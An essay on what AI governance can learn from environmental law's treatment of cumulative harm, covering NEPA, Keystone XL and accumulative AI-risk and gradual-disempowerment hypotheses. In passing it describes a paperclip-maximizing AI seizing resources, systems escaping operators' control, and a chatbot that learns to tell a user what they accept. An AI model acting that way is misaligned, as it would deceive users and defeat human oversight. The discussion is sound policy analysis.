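# What AI governance can learn from how environmental law handles diffuse, cumulative harm

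## Harm that builds up from many small contributions, and its counterpart in AI

Governments use environmental law to protect air, water, soil, wildlife and human health. Some of it deals with single disasters, such as an oil spill or a burst dam, where investigators can usually find out who did what. Much of the rest deals with harm such as smog over a city, a river slowly drained by a thousand farms, or a climate that warms with every tonne of carbon dioxide emitted. This harm is diffuse, meaning that so many actors contribute to it that no single one is clearly responsible. It is also cumulative, meaning that it comes from the sum or interaction of many contributions, each of which may be minor.

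AI governance, a younger field than environmental law, consists of the laws, standards and company rules for building and using artificial intelligence. Much of it addresses events that someone could date and investigate, such as a cyberattack or a system that slips out of its operators' control. Some researchers also worry about a slower possible harm. Firms, ministries and households hand work and decisions to AI systems one lawful step at a time, and together those steps might leave people in general with little influence over the economy, public institutions and the decisions that shape their lives. If this harm would build up from many sources, like smog, more than it would come from a single event, like an oil spill, then AI governance can draw on the methods environmental law has developed over half a century and learn from how they failed.

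### A lake with 400 outfalls

A hypothetical lake can absorb 10 tonnes of phosphorus a year. Above that amount, algae bloom, and when they die and rot, the water loses its oxygen and the fish suffocate. Local law requires a permit only for outfalls that discharge more than 100 kilograms a year, because its drafters assumed that smaller amounts could not matter. Over forty years, 400 farms, workshops and households each lay a pipe that discharges 60 kilograms a year into the lake. None of them needs a permit or breaks the law, but together they discharge 24 tonnes a year, which is enough to kill the fish.

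No farmer has much reason to close a pipe, because closing one only reduces the load from 24,000 to 23,940 kilograms, and the fish still die. Nor can anyone identify one pipe as the cause. The 167th pipe took the total past 10,000 kilograms, but it carried the same amount as the first.

The 100-kilogram rule is a source limit, which restricts what each contributor may do. It protects the lake only while contributors are few. Tightening it to 25 kilograms would bring the total from 400 pipes down to 10 tonnes a year, but a 401st pipe would push the total above what the lake can bear. An ambient limit caps the total burden on the lake, in this case at 10 tonnes a year from all pipes together. This cap follows directly from what the lake can bear, but it doesn't specify what each farmer may do. Someone has to count the pipes and divide the 10 tonnes, whether by equal cuts, by priority for the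 oldest users or by auction, and each method puts the burden on different people.

Both kinds of limit depend on a baseline, the earlier condition against which people measure later change. A swimmer could see eight metres down before the first pipe went in and can now see only two, an average loss of 1.5 centimetres per pipe. An inspector who uses last summer's lake as the baseline will find almost no effect from the newest pipe and will miss the loss of three quarters of the lake's clarity over forty years.

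### Four tasks for the law

The activities that add up to cumulative harm vary widely in size. In *Introducing Cumulative Environmental Impacts as a Central Problem for Law*, the opening chapter of *Regulating a Thousand Cuts*, the legal scholar Rebecca Nelson (2025) describes the Bathurst caribou of northern Canada, a herd in decline as diamond mines, roads and mineral exploration spread across its range. Many projects of that size are already heavily regulated. At the other extreme, cooking smoke, traffic fumes, poor food and heat waves together damage people's health, though few rules cover the small acts behind them. Cumulative harm therefore often comes from small contributions, but it doesn't have to. In both cases, nobody is responsible for managing the combined harm.

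Societies do correct this kind of harm, but often late and in ways that create a new problem. Nelson recounts that in late nineteenth-century London, some 200,000 horses produced more than 2 million tons of manure. Motor vehicles solved that problem, but their exhaust stunted the growth of children's lungs. In 2019 the city began to charge all but the cleanest vehicles, and the air improved dramatically.

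*Why Cumulative Environmental Problems Are Difficult and Implications for Law* (Nelson, 2025) draws on cognitive science, economics, ecology and public administration to explain why such problems persist even where there are many laws. It derives four tasks for the law: to conceptualise what it protects, to gather information, to intervene and to coordinate.

Conceptualising means deciding what the protected interest is (the thing a rule exists to keep intact, which Nelson calls the "matter of concern"), where it begins and ends, which baseline applies and how much change is too much. Scientists can inform these decisions but cannot supply the answers, because ecosystems keep changing and have no natural equilibrium. People who value a desert oasis as cultural heritage may tolerate different changes from people who value it as the habitat of an endangered fish. The invented lake's 10-tonne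 limit also depends on what people value. It is the limit for people who want living fish, and people who want to see eight metres down would need a lower one.

Information about cumulative harm is scarce for reasons that go beyond cost. One is what ecologists call shifting baseline syndrome. Young people never knew the earlier condition and older people forget it, so each generation takes a poorer environment as normal. Researchers have found this among fishers in Indonesia, Mexico and Tanzania. Long series of comparable measurements are the remedy, but monitoring many small sources can cost more than monitoring a few large ones, and the owners of small sources object that their contributions are too small to warrant it. Companies also claim that their data are trade secrets, and some officials would rather not know. Measurements are also of little use until someone relates them to the interest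 being protected, since taking an amount of water that a large river can easily spare may ruin a stream in dry country.

Well-informed people may still do nothing. The lake's farmers feel that acting is futile, and politicians face the drawbacks of action before the next election, while the benefits come after it. Nelson also describes a "single action bias", in which decision-makers worry less once they have taken one measure, even where the problem calls for several. Blame is also hard to assign, because ethicists usually look for causation, knowledge and intent, and none of the pipe owners meant to kill fish. Under one alternative in the literature, every contributor is responsible in proportion to their ability to avoid the outcome, whatever they intended, provided that they know beforehand that they will be held responsible and can change what they do.

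Because the effects are uncertain, scholars have long advised regulators to act, observe and adjust, a practice called adaptive management. This conflicts with people's sense that a permit should not change once it is settled. Nelson also notes an exception that matters for AI, which is that the method does not suit extreme existential risks because they are too rare and too devastating to learn from.

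Coordination is the remaining task. Without it, some agencies buy out houses on a floodplain while builders put up new ones there. Research on shared resources such as pastures and fisheries shows that users can govern themselves without the state when they are fairly few and alike, know the resource's boundaries and can watch one another. Cumulative problems tend to lack all of these conditions, which is Nelson's main reason for thinking they need formal rules. The tasks also depend on one another. For example, an agency with perfect data on a lake cannot prevent a fish kill if it has no power to close a polluting pipe.

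This is a persuasive list of places to look for gaps, but it is not yet a tested method. Nelson illustrates the tasks with rules from 73 jurisdictions in 55 countries, chosen for their variety, and leaves how well those rules work to later research.

### AI risk that accumulates

The contrast between the oil spill and the smog has a counterpart in writing on AI. In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh (2024) distinguishes two hypotheses about how AI could cause an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a decline from which humanity could not recover. On the decisive hypothesis, the catastrophe comes from an abrupt, large-scale event. The standard example is a superintelligent system that is given the task of making paperclips and seizes the world's resources to make more of them. On the accumulative hypothesis, many smaller disruptions weaken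 society's ability to recover, until a triggering event causes an irreversible collapse. Kasirzadeh compares this with greenhouse gas emissions, which each seem minor but together may change the climate irreversibly.

A thought experiment set in 2040 illustrates how such harms could accumulate. Fabricated media have made rational public debate nearly impossible, household devices are vulnerable to hackers, surveillance has eroded trust in government, and automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025. None of these is fatal by itself, but then an AI-driven cyberattack blacks out power grids on three continents. Markets crash, riots follow, and governments cannot organise a common response because they no longer trust one another and their citizens no longer trust them. Regional wars grow into larger ones.

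The comparison with greenhouse gases fits the causes of AI harm better than the way it builds up. Tonnes of carbon dioxide are interchangeable, so scientists can add them up. A fabricated video, a lost job and a hacked refrigerator have no common unit, so they must interact to produce a larger harm. The argument therefore depends on how strongly they interact, and on critical thresholds in society, whose values Kasirzadeh leaves to later work. Kasirzadeh answers the objection that past civilisations collapsed without ending humanity by arguing that the modern world is far more tightly connected, as the spread of COVID-19 and its economic effects showed. The pandemic is good evidence that shocks travel fast, but weaker evidence that they do permanent damage.

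Kasirzadeh would address decisive risks through central control, modeled on nuclear non-proliferation, and accumulative risks through a network of bodies that each monitor a sector and share their findings. The network would work much as financial regulators do when they look for risks to the banking system as a whole.

Harm can also accumulate in one person's conversations with a chatbot. Li, Jiang and Liu (2026), in *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks*, imagine someone who keeps asking an assistant whether a quarrel proves that other people cannot be trusted. Each reply is sympathetic, plausible and within the rules. Over many sessions the assistant learns which explanations the user accepts and offers more of them, until the user finds it hard to consider other readings of the quarrel. Like the lake's 100-kilogram rule, a safety test that scores replies one at a time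 would miss the cumulative effect, because each reply passes on its own.

Li and colleagues give three reasons why such harm escapes notice. First, no single moment attracts attention. Second, its cause is hard to establish, because a user who grows lonelier while talking to an assistant may be lonelier because of it or may have turned to it out of loneliness. Third, measuring the harm requires choosing an outcome, a duration and a baseline, which a test of single outputs does not. They call this blind spot "trajectory neglect". Their example is only an illustration, and they state that research on social media does not prove repeated AI use harmful. One study they cite found that companion chatbots briefly reduced loneliness.

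### Institutions that need people

Kasirzadeh's scenario ends in a crash. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes the hypothesis that people lose influence over the economy, culture and the state step by step as AI replaces them, without the need for a crash or a sudden takeover.

The argument starts from the observation that these systems serve people tolerably well, and gives two reasons. People deliberately exert some control over them, through votes, strikes, boycotts and everyday purchases. The systems also cannot run without people, which is easy to overlook because it has always been true. In the United States, pay for labour has stayed near 60% of national output for over a century, and consumer spending stands at around 70%. Firms produce what people want because people have wages to spend. Governments need taxpayers, soldiers and clerks, and that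 need has historically pushed them to build schools and extend political rights. In what political scientists call rentier states, governments live on oil revenue instead and have less need to listen to their citizens.

Suppose that AI systems come to do most of the work, so that wages shrink as a share of income, tax revenue comes from AI profits, and machines staff the police and the ministries. Institutions then need people less, and people have less deliberate control over them, since a strike has no force against an employer who can do without the strikers. This can happen without anyone planning it. Each office that automates adds a little to the loss of control, as each pipe adds a little to the pollution of a lake. A firm that insists on human approval for every decision loses business to one that does not, and states face the same pressure from rival states.

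Kulveit and colleagues argue that when healthy institutions rescue failing ones, they can simply move the burden. If the state taxes AI firms and pays everyone an income, people keep their purchasing power, but they now depend on a state that no longer depends on them. Culture is no more reliable a safeguard. Customs that ruined communities tended to die out with them, and that check weakens once machines can keep a culture going. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a set of rough notes on the argument, calls it a great point that cultural change has so far stayed within the range that keeps people economically productive, and so alive.

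The outcome could be relative, with people materially comfortable but having little influence over important decisions, or absolute, with people unable to secure basic necessities. Kulveit and colleagues regard even the relative form as an enormous loss, and the whole process as a possible existential catastrophe.

### A hypothesis and its critics

All this is a hypothesis. Kulveit and colleagues cite the labour share as a sign of society's dependence on people, but it has been stable, so it is evidence of that dependence and not of its decline. The example of rentier states supports one link in the proposed chain, between tax and accountability, but doesn't test the others. It is also unclear whether anyone could measure human influence well enough to detect a trend.

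According to *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), disempowerment is permanent only if people lose meaningful influence and have no realistic means of ever restoring it. Dependence on machines does not necessarily lead to this, since people routinely delegate decisions while keeping ways to change the goals and the rules. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) describes how humanity might keep control of what it cares about even without directly controlling AI systems.

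In August 2026, Petr Jedlička (2026) criticised the scenarios of Kasirzadeh and of Kulveit and colleagues on more sociological grounds. In *Why do we need social singularity?*, he objects that both scenarios have society slide towards disaster without resistance, whereas people interpret what happens to them, organise and push back. English textile workers broke power looms in 1811 and 1812, farm labourers wrecked threshing machines two decades later, and American screenwriters demanded rules on the use of AI in 2023. AI will also spread unevenly because the European Union, China and the United States have different institutions, which makes uniform disempowerment less likely. Jedlička even expects that fear of advanced AI might redirect its development before the technology arrives, a break he calls the "social singularity".

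Jedlička overstates part of this criticism by writing that both scenarios contain only feedback that makes matters worse. Kasirzadeh allows for partial recoveries and describes a capacity for self-correction that gradually weakens. Kulveit and colleagues discuss countermeasures, from mandatory human oversight to progressive taxes on AI revenue. They also consider revolt, but expect that a state with AI-run surveillance and security forces could prevent it.

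The historical cases support both sides. Jedlička concedes that the direct impact of machine-breaking was often short-lived. Striking screenwriters have leverage because studios need their scripts, and Kulveit and colleagues expect that kind of need to shrink. Much of the disagreement is therefore about whether people will organise while employers and governments still depend on their labour and taxes. The effects of uneven diffusion are also ambiguous. A country that holds back preserves a working example for others, but it may also fall behind, and Kulveit and colleagues fear a world in which the states with the most disempowered populations have the most powerful economies.

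People might also fail to notice the harm. *Memetic Capture* (2026) argues that cultural disempowerment conceals itself, because culture forms the preferences by which people judge culture. A drift caused by AI could therefore feel like a change of taste and never like a loss. This resembles the shifting baseline, except that the observer changes as well as the lake. The hypothesis is hard to test, because if contentment counts as a symptom, hardly any observation could count against it. The protests that Jedlička lists also suggest that many people do notice the economic side of disempowerment.

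Jedlička concedes that events could follow the gradual scenarios for a long time before unrest interrupts them, and that societies may not correct themselves again just because they have before. The critique makes a smooth, worldwide and unopposed decline look unlikely, but it leaves open a contested decline that people reverse in some places and not in others, as has happened with most environmental damage.

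### Borrowing from environmental law

Legal change can be argued for without settling that dispute. The legal scholar Nathalie Smuha did so in *Beyond the individual* (2021), before either scenario appeared, on the basis of nearer harms. A biased facial recognition system harms the person it misidentifies, and it harms a group when its errors fall on people of one skin colour. It also damages the interest that everyone, including people who are never scanned, has in living in a society that treats its citizens equally. Smuha calls this societal harm, and says it can also damage the shared interests in democracy and the rule of law.

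European law relies heavily on individuals to defend such interests in court, and Smuha identifies three reasons why they will not. The knowledge gap problem is that people seldom learn that an opaque system has affected them, and can rarely prove it. The threshold problem is that the harm to each person is too small to justify the cost of a challenge. The egocentrism problem is that people consent to a practice for personal gain while the damage falls on society. A resident of the invented lake faces all three problems. She does not know whose pipe clouded her water, would not sue over a centimetre and a half, and probably benefits from a pipe of her own.

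Among those who cause the harm, responsibility is hard to assign because many people each contribute a part. This is known as the problem of many hands. Smuha finds it at several levels of AI use. Different companies build the components of a system, different employees shape how an organisation uses it, and many organisations deploy similar systems that interact, so there may be no single faulty part.

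Environmental law met the same obstacles by treating a clean environment as society's own interest, so that its protection would not hang on one injured person's willingness to sue. Smuha takes three proposals from it:

- **Public oversight.** Developers and users of AI would have to meet standards that authorities enforce. A public body that wanted AI in its decision-making would first publish an impact assessment, a study of likely effects made before the decision, and anyone could comment on it. The model is the environmental impact assessment.
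- **Public monitoring.** An agency would collect independent information on what AI does to society over the long term, as the European Environment Agency does for nature and pollution.
- **Rights without individual harm.** Any member of society could obtain information on AI in public use, comment on plans and challenge unlawful decisions in court, without first proving a personal injury. The Aarhus Convention, a treaty on environmental information, participation and access to justice, already grants such rights in its own field.

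Measured against these, the European Commission's draft AI Act of April 2021 did well only on oversight. Smuha found that it included no monitoring of effects on society and no new rights for the public. The draft also treated each system's risk in isolation and ignored the cumulative effect of its widespread use, like a limit on each source of pollution that ignores the total reaching the lake. EU legislators amended the draft before adopting it.

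The proposals would expose individual sources of harm and give people standing to complain about them, but none sets an ambient limit, a cap on the total harm. Such a limit for AI would require a measurable quantity, and Smuha acknowledges that damage to the rule of law is harder to measure than an oil spill. She suggests breaking such interests into components that can be scored, as the World Justice Project, which ranks countries on the rule of law, does in its index.

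Smuha also chose the environmental mechanisms for their logic and did not examine their shortcomings. There are substantial doubts about the impact assessment. Nelson cites empirical research suggesting that it does not necessarily have much effect on what decision-makers do.

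## The US environmental impact statement and its cumulative effects rule

The impact assessment that Smuha took as a model began with the National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA), which President Nixon signed in 1970. The Act requires US federal agencies to study the environmental effects of a major action before they decide on it. For most of the period from 1978 to 2025, federal regulations also required agencies to add a project's effects to those of everything else affecting the same air, water or wildlife, whoever was responsible. That second requirement has now largely disappeared. It rested on a presidential order that a later president revoked, and many people in both parties had come to think that the studies took too long.

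### How a review works

The process starts when a federal agency wants to build, fund or approve something. It covers private projects only when they need federal permission, which leaves gaps. In *Sierra Club v. United States Army Corps* (2015), for example, the D.C. Circuit appeals court held that officials did not have to study the whole Flanagan South oil pipeline, because parts of it needed no federal permit.

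Agencies exempt routine actions from study. When they are unsure whether an action's effects will be significant, they write an environmental assessment, a shorter study for which the Act allows up to a year. If they find no significant effect, they publish that finding and the review ends. Otherwise they must prepare a full environmental impact statement. In the Supreme Court's *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County* (2025), Justice Brett Kavanaugh quoted the original Act's list of what a statement had to cover: the proposal's impact, any unavoidable harm, the alternatives, the balance between short-term use and long-term productivity, and any irreversible commitment of resources. The alternatives include doing nothing, so that readers can compare the project with it. Since 2023 Congress has limited a statement to 150 pages, not counting appendices, and to two years' work.

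The agency publishes a draft, invites comments from other agencies and the public, answers them in the final version and then records its decision. Opponents can sue at that point. NEPA doesn't mention lawsuits, but a federal appeals court ruled in 1971 that judges could review whether agencies had complied, and judges have done so since. They ask whether the agency took a "hard look" at the consequences and explained its decision reasonably. If it did not, they can send the study back to the agency and cancel the approval in the meantime.

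None of this obliges an agency to choose the less harmful option. The Supreme Court confirmed this in 1989 in *Robertson v. Methow Valley Citizens Council*, a case about a ski resort on national forest land. The Forest Service had to discuss ways of reducing the damage, but it did not have to adopt any. The planning scholar Robert Paterson (2026), in *After Cumulative Effects*, quotes the Court's summary that NEPA prohibits "uninformed—rather than unwise—agency action". An office reviewing a new pipe into the invented lake could report that the fish will die and then permit the pipe. But the Act requires officials to consider the harm beforehand, and it allows the public to hold them to account for tolerating it.

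### Counting other people's actions

The Act does not use the term "cumulative effects". The Council on Environmental Quality, a White House office, added the concept in binding regulations in 1978. It defined a cumulative impact as the combined effect of a proposal and other past, present and reasonably foreseeable actions, "regardless of what agency (Federal or non-Federal) or person ...". The council also said that such impacts can result from individually minor but collectively significant actions.

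The clause about other agencies and persons was the most important part of the rule because it required an agency to report harm from sources it did not control. An office reviewing a 401st pipe had to report the 24 tonnes from the other 400 pipes as well as the 60 kilograms the new one would add, even though it had never issued a permit for any of the 400 and could not close them. Without the clause, the office could have truthfully reported only the 60 kilograms.

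Courts and regulators also barred agencies from escaping the duty by segmentation, the legal term for cutting a large project into pieces that are each too small to matter. *The Future of NEPA and Federal Permitting After Eagle County* (Kranz and Perls, 2025) describes the usual test, which is that a piece must have "independent utility", meaning that it would be worth building without the others. In *Kleppe v. Sierra Club* (1976), the Supreme Court also said that an agency must consider proposals together when they are pending before it at the same time and have combined effects on a region.

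An agency can also study a whole policy at once in a programmatic statement. For example, before the government leases land for coal mining across the country, it can assess the whole leasing programme, and later reviews of single mines can refer back to that study. Since 2023 an agency may rely on a programmatic statement for five years without reviewing it again, unless circumstances change substantially. Programmatic statements are the part of NEPA best suited to cumulative harm, but they only work if someone proposes a programme. In *Kleppe* the Sierra Club wanted one statement on coal development across the Northern Great Plains. The Court refused to require it because no agency had proposed a plan for the region, and many separate mines did not amount to a proposal.

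### Keystone XL

The long dispute over the Keystone XL pipeline illustrates most of these rules. In September 2008 the Canadian company TransCanada asked for permission to pipe crude oil from Alberta's oil sands to refineries on the US Gulf Coast. A pipeline that crosses the border needs a presidential permit, so the State Department led the review.

The department published a first statement in 2011, then decided it needed more information on routes around the Sand Hills, an environmentally sensitive region of Nebraska. Congress tried to force a decision within 60 days, and the government refused the permit. The company applied again in 2012 with a route that avoided the region. The State Department's *Final Supplemental Environmental Impact Statement for the Keystone XL Project* (2014) records about 1.5 million comments on the draft, of which 99% were form letters and fewer than 17,000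 were unique.

The company had meanwhile split off the southern leg, from Oklahoma to the Gulf Coast, saying that it had economic value of its own. That leg crossed no border and needed no presidential permit. The Army Corps of Engineers had authority over its water crossings, but the Corps had issued a general permit for utility lines that destroyed no more than half an acre of water or wetland per project. As the Tenth Circuit (2015) explained, the Corps treats each separate and distant crossing as a "single and complete project". The pipeline ran about 485 miles and crossed more than 2,000 waterways, according to the court's opinion on FindLaw. If every crossing had used its full allowance, the total would have passed 1,000 acres, so the half-acre limit has the same weakness as the lake's 100-kilogram rule.

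Environmental groups challenged the permit and lost. The judges held that the groups had waived their argument that the Corps had neglected cumulative effects, so the court never decided that question, according to WSMT Law's *The 10th Circuit Rebuffs Environmental Groups’ Challenges to Keystone XL Pipeline Permit*.

The dispute over the northern leg was mostly about the climate, and the answer depended on what officials counted. The Congressional Research Service's *Keystone XL* gives the department's estimates for that pipeline alone. The last row of the table comes from the department's separate review of the Alberta Clipper, another pipeline from Alberta, which its owner wanted to expand.

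| What the count includes | Million tonnes of CO2 equivalent a year |
|---|---|
| Running the pipeline | 1.44 |
| Extracting, transporting, refining and burning the oil | 147 to 168 |
| The same, minus emissions from the crude oil it would replace | 1.3 to 27.4 |
| Net emissions of Keystone XL and the Alberta Clipper expansion together | 2.1 to 49.9 |

The State Department concluded that approving or refusing any single pipeline was unlikely to change how much oil companies extracted, because trains or other pipelines would carry the oil instead. The lake's farmers could say the same about closing one pipe. But the department also said that if oil stayed at around $65 to $75 a barrel and nobody built any new pipelines, the extra cost of rail could reduce production substantially, possibly by more than Keystone XL's whole capacity. The pipelines together could therefore affect production,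 even though any single one was unlikely to.

Secretary of State John Kerry refused the Keystone XL pipeline a permit in November 2015, partly to protect American leadership on climate policy. The Trump administration granted the permit in March 2017, relying on the same 2014 environmental impact statement. NEPA lets the agency decide how to weigh environmental effects against other interests, so reaching opposite decisions from the same statement did not by itself make either one unlawful.

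Environmental and Indigenous groups sued, and Judge Brian Morris of the U.S. District Court for the District of Montana decided the case, *Indigenous Environmental Network et al v. United States Department of State*, in 2018. He accepted the State Department's 2014 market analysis as reasonable for its time. But the department had expected oil to cost $100 to $140 a barrel over twenty years, and the price soon dropped to nearly $38, so he ordered an update. He also found that the department had counted Keystone XL's emissions in isolation while it was also reviewing the Alberta Clipper expansion. The department replied that the omission was harmless because the Alberta Clipper study contained the combined figure. Morris rejected this because the top of the combined range was almost twice as high as for Keystone XL alone, and he could not assume that officials would have made the same decision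 had they seen it. He cancelled the approval and halted construction until the department supplemented its study.

President Trump issued a new permit in his own name in March 2019, and the lawsuit over the old one lapsed. President Biden revoked the new permit in January 2021, and the company abandoned the pipeline that June. The reviews had led to a change of route, produced the emissions figures and taken a great deal of time, but they never settled whether the country should have the pipeline. Two changes of president had more influence on that decision than any of the reviews' findings.

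### A railway in Utah

The case that changed NEPA concerned an 88-mile railway to carry crude oil out of the Uinta Basin in Utah. The Surface Transportation Board, which approves new railways, studied the line's effects on wetlands, wildlife and air. It gave less attention to the extra drilling in the basin and refining on the Gulf Coast, though it estimated that the additional oil could cause between 0.04% and 0.1% of the world's greenhouse gas emissions. Justice Sonia Sotomayor noted that Ireland and Sweden each cause about 0.1%. The Board approved the railway in December 2021. In 2023 the D.C. Circuit cancelled the approval, reasoning that the drilling and refining were foreseeable and that the Board could have prevented them by refusing the railway.

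The Supreme Court reversed that judgment 8–0 on May 29, 2025. Kavanaugh, writing for five justices, told judges to defer to agencies on how far a study should reach, as long as their choices fall within a "broad zone of reasonableness". He gave two further reasons why the Board had done enough.

One was proximate cause, the legal idea that someone answers only for harms closely enough connected to what they did. The railway might lead to more oil wells, but the wells would be separate projects with their own owners, and Kavanaugh held that a separate project breaks the causal chain, even if it is foreseeable or would not exist without the railway. Distant effects of the project itself can still count, such as runoff that harms fish many miles downstream.

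The other reason was that the Board has no authority over wells or refineries, and railways must carry any lawful cargo on reasonable request. Kavanaugh relied on a 2004 case in which the president had decided to admit Mexican trucks and an agency had to write the rules for them. The agency did not need to study the trucks' exhaust, because it had no power to keep them out.

Sotomayor and two other justices agreed with the result, but only because the agency's authority was limited. In their view, NEPA requires an agency to study only information it could act on, so an agency with broader powers must study more. Under Kavanaugh's opinion, even a powerful agency may leave out the effects of separate projects. This difference is important for cumulative harm because almost all such harm comes from separate projects.

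Legal Planet's *A Critical Analysis of the Seven County Opinion* (2025) accepts the majority's starting point, that a review concerns the proposed action, as sensible given the text of the Act. It disputes the majority's claim about the causal chain. Paterson objects that the Court changed the test agencies apply, from whether an effect was a foreseeable result of their decision to whether they regulate the activity that produces it. The new test is incompatible with a duty to count actions "regardless of what agency" takes them.

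Paterson applies the ruling to Keystone XL and concludes that it would have made the most important parts of the pipeline's environmental reviews optional. This is convincing for the extraction, refining and burning of the oil, which the State Department did not regulate and which caused about 99% of the life-cycle emissions. It is less convincing for the comparison with the Alberta Clipper. Paterson argues that the department regulated only one of the two pipelines, but Morris's order records that the department issued permits for both. A court might therefore still apply the older rule about proposals pending before one agency.

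### How the regulations went

The justices did not rule on cumulative effects, and by then the regulation that required agencies to study them was no longer in force. The first Trump administration repealed the 1978 definition in 2020, and the Biden administration restored it in 2022. In January 2025 President Trump revoked the 1977 order by President Carter that had given the council its power to issue binding rules. The next month the council withdrew all its NEPA regulations, effective April 11, and it confirmed the withdrawal in a final rule in January 2026. In its guidance, the council notes that the relevant section of the Act does not contain the term "cumulative effects".

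Each agency now follows its own procedures, and many of the new ones no longer require a separate cumulative effects analysis. Some also set very short deadlines. According to Kranz and Perls, the Department of the Interior gave itself 28 days to complete a full impact statement for projects under the president's declared energy emergency. In June 2025 the department approved the expansion of the Bull Mountains coal mine in Montana. The additional coal is to go to Japan and South Korea, and the department wrote that it did not have to analyse the burning of that coal because it had no control over how the coal was used.

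The courts have mostly sided with the agencies. *One Year After Seven County* (2026), by WilmerHale, a law firm that advises developers on such reviews, examined dozens of decisions that applied the ruling and found that agencies won more than 80% of them. When judges found mistakes, they tended to let the approval stand while the agency corrected its study. The D.C. Circuit dropped its own 2017 requirement that regulators of gas pipelines estimate the emissions from burning the gas.

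The 80% figure is hard to interpret without a comparable figure from before the ruling, and agencies had been winning NEPA cases in the Supreme Court since the 1970s. Agencies have still lost some cases over cumulative effects, when they left out obviously adjacent projects or skipped the analysis entirely. WilmerHale expects such losses to become rarer, because most of the cases so far concern decisions made under the old regulations.

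### The cost of delay and the cost of not knowing

Kavanaugh justified a narrower NEPA by arguing that opponents had turned a modest procedure into a way to stop projects they disliked, including wind and solar farms. He said agencies that feared lawsuits wrote ever longer studies, and some projects became too slow and expensive to build. The Utah railway fits this account, since construction had not begun almost three and a half years after the Board approved it. Kavanaugh put the railway's study at more than 3,600 pages, but Sotomayor counted a 600-page report and treated the rest as appendices and answers to comments.

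The evidence on delay in general is weaker than the majority's language suggests. Kavanaugh's source for the claim that opponents fight even clean energy projects was a brief by the US Chamber of Commerce and other groups. Kranz and Perls cite empirical research that found NEPA seldom delays a project significantly, and that when it does, the usual causes are understaffed agencies and overlapping, inconsistent standards. If that is right, shorter studies will not help much, and cuts to agency staff could make the delays worse. Kranz and Perls also point to large renewable energy projects in which early talks with affected communities prevented later delays.

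The drawback to these savings is that nobody will now have to gather the information left out. Both opinions in the Utah case assume that other agencies will deal with the wells and refineries. Kranz and Perls call it a myth that such effects are always someone else's problem, because most federal environmental laws regulate one source and one pollutant at a time. A refinery and a well may each have a permit and a regulator, yet nobody is required to study their combined effects.

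The harm from delaying a project is hard to compare with the harm from skipping a study. A railway's delay can be measured against its schedule and budget, whereas the harm from a missing study is spread over many later decisions and may never be traced to it. How much the studies achieve is also uncertain. The detour around the Sand Hills suggests that studies can improve a project, but two administrations read the same climate figures for Keystone XL and reached opposite decisions.

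Part of the expense arose because the 1978 rule required a full calculation of cumulative effects for each project that needed a permit. The Alberta Clipper study already contained the combined emissions of the Alberta Clipper and Keystone pipelines, but a judge still had to order the State Department to include them in the Keystone study. It would have been cheaper for one body to calculate the total once and for each project to refer to it, which is the idea behind a programmatic statement.

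### Who would study the combined effect of AI deployments?

Existing AI laws that require assessments mostly apply them to a single system or model. Suppose a country went further and told every regulator to assess the AI uses it approves, but only for effects it has the power to prevent. The banking supervisor would study credit scoring, and the medicines agency would study diagnostic software. No regulator would study the combined effect of thousands of deployments, because none has power over all of them. The loss of human influence that Kulveit and colleagues fear runs across sectors, from wages to taxes to the state's need for its citizens. Each regulator could truthfully write that this loss comes mainly from separate projects under someone else's authority. Many deployments would not need a regulator's approval, much as stretches of the Flanagan South pipeline lay outside federal control.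 For example, a firm needs no permit to give its accountants an AI assistant.

A programmatic assessment of one sector would close part of this gap. For example, a ministry might fund 50 regional offices, each with 40 caseworkers who decide disability benefit claims. The offices buy software that drafts the decisions, and each purchase or upgrade lets an office leave two posts empty. Anyone who assesses a single purchase will find that it removes 2 of the 2,000 caseworkers, or 0.1%, and speeds up the work. After ten such purchases in every office, half the people who could decide a claim unaided are gone. If the software then fails, or the ministry wants claims decided on different principles, the remaining staff can handle only half the claims themselves.

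A programmatic assessment would use the year before the first purchase as its baseline and assess all 50 offices together. It could track how often caseworkers change the software's drafts and how many offices depend on the same supplier. It would also have to compare alternatives, such as reserving a share of claims for people to decide without the software. An office that wanted the next upgrade would then refer to the sector's total instead of recalculating it.

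NEPA's history suggests two ways such an assessment could fail. No one in this example proposes to halve the number of caseworkers, so under the reasoning in *Kleppe* there would be nothing to assess. A law would have to require the study automatically, for example once a fifth of the offices use the software. The study would also go out of date quickly, as the department's oil price forecast for Keystone XL did. A two-year study of AI would describe software that the offices had already replaced. A short annual count would serve the ministry better than one long report.

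The authority test causes few problems within this sector, because the ministry funds all the offices and could act on whatever it learned. Accountancy and retail have no comparable ministry. Even the benefits ministry could do little about wider consequences, such as the taxes its former caseworkers no longer pay or a supplier that several ministries can no longer do without. Sotomayor's reasoning suggests a solution. If a study should contain the information its reader can act on, then a study of effects across sectors should go to a reader with powers across sectors, which in most countries means the legislature. A national audit office or statistics agency could prepare it without having power over any deployment. A statute would need to impose this duty, since the American one lasted only until a president revoked the order behind it.

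Such a body would still lack a common unit for adding up effects from different sectors, and no one would have to act on its findings. European law on protected habitats makes approval depend on the combined effects. Under a law modeled on NEPA, however, the ministry could approve the next upgrade even after reading that half its caseworkers were gone.

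## Impact assessments for algorithms and AI models

In April 2018 the AI Now Institute, a research group in New York, proposed adapting environmental impact assessment to government software (Reisman, Schultz and colleagues, 2018, *Algorithmic Impact Assessments Report*). Public agencies would study automated decision systems much as they study roads and dams, so that affected communities could help decide where, if anywhere, such systems were acceptable. An agency would announce a system before buying it, publish its own assessment and invite comments. Outside researchers could examine the system over time, and people could challenge an inadequate assessment.

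Governments have since adopted several kinds of assessment, but they have mostly kept the study while dropping much of the public's role in it and even more of the cumulative effects analysis. The table compares four of these instruments as they stood in December 2026.

| | Canada's directive | EU fundamental rights assessment | EU systemic-risk assessment | California's Senate Bill 53 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
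| Status | In effect since 2019 | Adopted, but applies from December 2027 | Applies now; enforceable since August 2026 | Took effect in January 2026 |
| Who assesses | The federal department that uses the system | Public bodies, private providers of public services, some lenders and insurers | The company that provides the model | Large developers of the most capable models |
| Trigger | Automating all or part of a decision about a client | First use of a high-risk system | Placing a powerful model on the EU market; any earlier start is disputed | Release of a new model, and use inside the company |
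| Publication | Full results on a public portal | Summary in an EU database, for public authorities | Reports go to the regulator; the public gets summaries in some cases | Summaries for released models; those on internal use go to the state |
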